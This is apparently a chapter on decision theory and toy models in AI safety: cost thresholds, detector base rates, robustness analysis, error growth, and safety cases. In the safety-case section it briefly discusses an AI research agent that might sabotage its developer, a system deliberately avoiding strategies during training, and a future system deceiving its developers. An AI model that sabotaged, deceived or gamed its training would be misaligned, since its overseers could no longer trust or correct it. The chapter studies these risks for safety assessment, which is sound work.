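Suppose a company can prevent a harm of size L by paying C for a precaution. If the harm would otherwise happen with probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

A toy model can change p. Suppose experts put the odds of some danger at 1 to 2,000, and a modeller gets a result that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the odds become 3 to 2,000, which is a probability of about 0.0015. This is more than a thousandth, so it justifies a precaution that costs a thousandth of the harm. To justify one that costs a tenth of the harm, the result would have to be about 222 times as likely if the danger were real.

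The table gives the average costs if the harm would be $100 million.

| Choice | Before the model result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Take a precaution costing $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Take a precaution costing $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test whether the danger is real, and take the $10 million precaution only if it is | $5,000 plus the test | $15,000 plus the test |

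The model result makes the $100,000 precaution worthwhile when it wasn't before. If only the $10 million precaution is available, the company shouldn't take it yet, but it should be willing to pay up to $135,000 for a test that would settle the matter, up from $45,000 before the result. A weak model can therefore justify funding an experiment without justifying anything more expensive.

The calculation assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, p must exceed 2C/L, and even the $100,000 precaution is no longer worthwhile when p is 0.0015.

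The same rule applies to a company that wants to save money by removing a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs a thousandth as much as the harm would, and the chance of harm without it is 0.01. A toy model gives a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. This lowers the chance of harm to about 0.0034, which is still more than three times the threshold of 0.001, so the company should keep the safeguard.

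### When nobody knows the probability

The weak point in this reasoning is the odds of 1 to 2,000. For a danger that nobody has observed, experts might equally say 1 to 200 or 1 to 20,000. The model result raises these to probabilities of about 0.015 and 0.00015, and the $100,000 precaution is clearly worthwhile at the first probability and clearly not at the second. The factor of three is usually a guess as well.

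The size of the harm, L, can cause as much trouble. If L is a large number of deaths, people will disagree about how to compare it with money, and almost any precaution passes the test if they set L high enough. Averages also don't show that the company pays for the precaution while its users bear the harm. Precautions can also do harm. For example, a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide will abandon some people who needed to talk.

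The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav doubt that climate models can provide trustworthy probabilities. They propose a possibilistic approach, in which scientists instead report which outcomes are possible. Some outcomes are consistent with everything we know, some conflict with it, and many are still unsettled. Betz says scientists can either count only the outcomes that someone has shown to be possible or keep every outcome that nobody has ruled out. He favours the second option when people are planning for the worst case. Katzav wants models to identify outcomes that are objectively possible, not just epistemically possible.

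A decision-maker can then choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Suppose nobody can rule out that a chatbot will encourage self-harm late in a very long conversation. If the worst result of limiting conversation length is that some users are annoyed, the company should set the limit.

The approach works less well when every option has a terrible worst case. Releasing a medical chatbot could kill someone, and so could withholding it from people who have no doctor. A list of possible outcomes gives no reason to prefer either option, because it doesn't distinguish remote outcomes from likely ones.

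Betz also asked why we should regard a model's results as possible if its assumptions are false. This problem is worse for toy models than for climate models. As with the how-possibly explanations discussed earlier, the result must not depend on an assumption that is false of the target.

The probability of a common chatbot failure is easier to estimate than that of a climate outcome, because a developer can run a million test conversations and count the harmful ones. The possibilistic approach is most useful for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to count.

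### Real alarms and false ones

Harmful conversations are probably a small share of the total, so even a detector that catches all of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector flags all 10 along with 10 per cent of the 9,990 harmless ones. It raises 10 + 999 = 1,009 alarms, and only about 1 per cent of them are correct.

The same detector can look much better in a test. If researchers try it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, it raises 550 alarms, and 91 per cent of them are real. The difference comes from the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), which is 50 per cent in the test and 0.1 per cent in use. Tests of the tipping formula used questions likely to provoke bad output, so their success rates can't show what share of the formula's alarms would be real in ordinary use.

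Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on what the company does after an alarm. By the rule above, a response is worthwhile if its burden is less than a hundredth of the harm it prevents. Showing a helpline number probably meets this condition. Having a person read the conversation might, though reviewing all 1,009 alarms at three minutes each would take about 50 hours. Ending the conversation is harder to justify, because the company would cut off about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

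For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. Researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless conversations, with no false alarms, to be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. They would also need to test it on about 300 harmful conversations, and it would have to catch them all, for them to be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent.

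### Toy models with opposite conclusions

So far we have treated the model's result as evidence, but a sceptic can object that someone could have built another model that gave the opposite result. Suppose we want to know whether long conversations make a chatbot more dangerous.

Two plausible mechanisms can lead to opposite conclusions about the safety of long conversations. In one model, the developer's safety instructions take up 100 tokens, and the chatbot obeys them as long as they make up at least 5 per cent of the text, so it becomes dangerous once the text is longer than 2,000 tokens. In another model, the chatbot imitates its own earlier answers. It starts as if it had already given nine harmless answers and one harmful one, and the chance that its next answer is harmful equals the share of harmful answers so far. That chance falls from 10 per cent at the start to 1 per cent after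 90 harmless answers, so a conversation becomes safer the longer it goes well.

This objection concerns the factor of three. Suppose modellers would manage to build a model with a dangerous result 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. Their success is then three times as likely if the danger is real. But if they are ingenious enough to succeed 80 per cent of the time without any real danger, the factor is only 1.1. The probability then rises from 0.0005 to less than 0.0006, and the $100,000 precaution is no longer worthwhile.

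Agreement among several toy models may add little evidence, because models of the same system are rarely independent. Their makers tend to simplify the same things. Three independent models that each triple the odds that a danger is real would together multiply those odds by 27. But suppose the danger isn't real, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared false assumption makes all three models show it anyway. If each model still has a 30 per cent chance of a false result overall, the three together multiply the odds by only about 3.6, little more than one model does alone.

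The biologist Richard Levins gave a better version of this reply in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He recommended studying one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this method more precisely as robustness analysis. A scientist looks for a result that many models share, finds the structure they have in common, and then checks how much everything else can change before the result disappears.

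A standard example concerns predators and their prey. In the simplest model, V prey and P predators change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = eaVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how often predators catch prey, and e is the number of new predators per catch. The numbers balance at V = m/(ea) and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. If r is 1, m is 0.5 and the pesticide changes each by 0.2, there are 40 per cent more prey and 20 per cent fewer predators. A farmer who sprays an insect pest that has natural enemies may therefore end up with more of the pest.

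Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect in models that add a limit on the number of prey or on the predators' appetite. The effect depends on how each species affects the other's growth, not on those details. Their analysis shows that the effect will occur in a real field if the field has this structure and nothing else interferes. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had objected in 1993 that agreement among models is no evidence about the world if all of them could be false. They were right about agreement alone, so someone still has to check that the structure exists in the field.

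Robustness analysis helps a modeller decide which results are worth testing. In the one-head model of chatbots, for example, the finding that output turns bad is fairly robust to added layers, but the timing isn't.

The strongest reply is to register predictions before anyone knows the outcome, as Sornette's group did with market bubbles. Suppose a correct model would predict the first harmful sentence in a conversation to within one sentence 80 per cent of the time, and a simple rule would do so 20 per cent of the time. Each success is then four times as likely if the model is correct, and each failure is four times as likely if it isn't. Eight successes and two failures in ten independent cases multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. Someone who had put the odds that the model was correct at 1 to 2,000 should now put them at about 2 to 1.

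Even successful registered predictions are evidence only about the systems and questions tested. They don't show whether the toy model works on a larger chatbot or for a failure that the test didn't include.

### Small errors that grow

People who accept that a toy model is slightly wrong often assume that its predictions will be slightly wrong too. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, gave a simple counterexample. Take a model that turns any number x between 0 and 1 into y = 4x(1 − x), and then does the same to the result, again and again. The true system does this too, but at each step it also subtracts 0.02y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.005. Starting both from exactly 0.2 gives the following values:

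| Step | Model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

After eight steps the model is useless as a forecast, although its equation was almost right and its starting point was perfect. In the better-known butterfly effect, a small error in the starting point grows, and forecasters can allow for that by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call the growth of errors in the equation itself the hawkmoth effect. They point out that varying the starting point doesn't allow for these errors, because every run uses the same wrong equation.

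The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that this threatens climate projections much less than it seems. The general theorems behind the argument don't establish how fast errors grow in a realistic model or how large they become. Winsberg and others later questioned how common such sensitivity is. Climate projections also concern averages over decades, not the weather on a particular day.

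The example above supports the critics on averages. Over a very long run, the model's values average 0.5 and those of the true system average about 0.4975, so an error that ruins the forecast for step 8 hardly affects the average. Whether the hawkmoth effect matters therefore depends on what the forecast is for. A chatbot feeds each token back in before it chooses the next one, so errors in a simplified model of it can accumulate. If the simplified model predicts each token correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right and a less than 1 per cent chance of getting 500 right. Forecasting the exact moment of a harmful turn is much riskier than forecasting how often such turns happen over a million conversations.

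Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. Probabilities calculated there leave out the chance that the model lacks something important. For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, and those models may well have excluded a banking collapse like that of 2007 and 2008. Adding the missing piece after each surprise doesn't solve the problem, because the next surprise may come from something else the model lacks.

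Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get from a model's results to conclusions about the real world. For "weather-like" tasks, people use the same model to make hundreds of forecasts and can compare them with what happened. For "climate-like" tasks, there may be only one forecast, and nobody will know whether it was right until it is too late to matter. Experts then have to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its models gave a 90 per cent range for the temperature in 2100, but its experts put the chance of the real temperature falling in that range at only about two in three.

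A similar correction can change a safety decision. Suppose a toy model gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. Experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case the chance of harm would be 5 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.59 per cent, nearly six times the model's figure. Most of that comes from the experts' estimates, so refining the model's own estimate would make little difference.

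A good record of predicting whether today's chatbots will say something harmful this week is only indirect evidence of an ability to predict whether a much more capable future system will deceive its developers. The first task is like forecasting the weather, while the second is closer to projecting the climate.

### Theory in safety cases

Developers and governments increasingly want such evidence in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case commonly consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The argument is the hard part for a toy model, because it might have to show why a calculation for a single attention head bears on whether a commercial chatbot is safe.

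Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds:

- Inability: the system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do great harm but behaves well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

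Developers can support the first two mostly with tests. A theory of how training shapes a network would matter most for trustworthiness, because no one can test every situation in which a capable system might misbehave.

Theory has had a small role in AI safety cases so far. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases for AI most often rest on empirical evidence. About 40 studies explicitly used test results, and six used evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. A physicist's toy model doesn't clearly fit any of the paper's seven families of evidence, including the "model-based" family, which consists of quantitative risk analyses and simulations.

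The clearest attempt to build a safety case on theory came from the UK AI Security Institute. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe it as the first sketch whose central evidence is theory about training and not test results. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. In training, two copies of the system debate a question and a judge rewards the winner. The argument has four steps:

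1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The last step is to assume that a hostile system chose every error. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 1 per cent are wrong, it might take 100 harmful actions, so the company has to show that a catastrophe would require more than 100.

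Proofs about the debate game would support the second step, but the first step is about real neural networks, where the sketch has the same gap as a toy model. Buhl and colleagues can cite a proof that a computer can efficiently solve a simpler kind of game, one small enough to write out as a table, but they call this weak evidence that ordinary training would solve their game. They also need to show that the system isn't deliberately avoiding some strategies during training, and they list six early ideas for doing so. One uses singular learning theory to look for additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch, and leave some of its boxes for evidence empty. This is a good way to use an unfinished theory, because readers can see which conclusions depend on the missing parts.

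Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, argue more broadly that safety cases for AI concentrate too much on whether a finished system passes its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one step in showing this. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a theory of training could be more useful before and during training, when developers choose data and methods, than as an extra argument at the end.

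It is also hard to turn a safety case into the probability the C/L rule requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) refers to "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible numbers, and recommends that people outside the company look for ways the argument could fail.

### What developers and regulators rely on

No developer or regulator is publicly known to have based a safety decision on a physics-style theory of neural networks. The closest legal example is probably the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a potential systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. That threshold relies on the rough empirical rule that more computing power makes models more capable, not on an explanation of how a network becomes dangerous.

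The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls on developers of general-purpose AI models to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, though they may use a rating such as "moderate". The methods it lists for evaluating models include benchmarks, attacks by testers, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. None is a physics-style theory, but the code does not exclude one, since developers must use risk modelling that is at least state of the art. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, including the past accuracy of similar assessments, so a theory with no record of successful predictions would need a wide margin.

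*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that developers watch for phase transitions during training as an early warning of dangerous abilities. To use such a warning, developers would need to know which transitions come before which abilities, and how often those transitions occur without a dangerous ability following.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind explained why it had left this kind of work out of its plans. It considered inability and control the most concrete bases for a safety case, and arguments from training incentives or a model's internal processes more speculative. It gave the science of deep learning as an example of a field not yet mature enough for it to be confident of the benefits, but said it would be keen to include such work given sufficient evidence.
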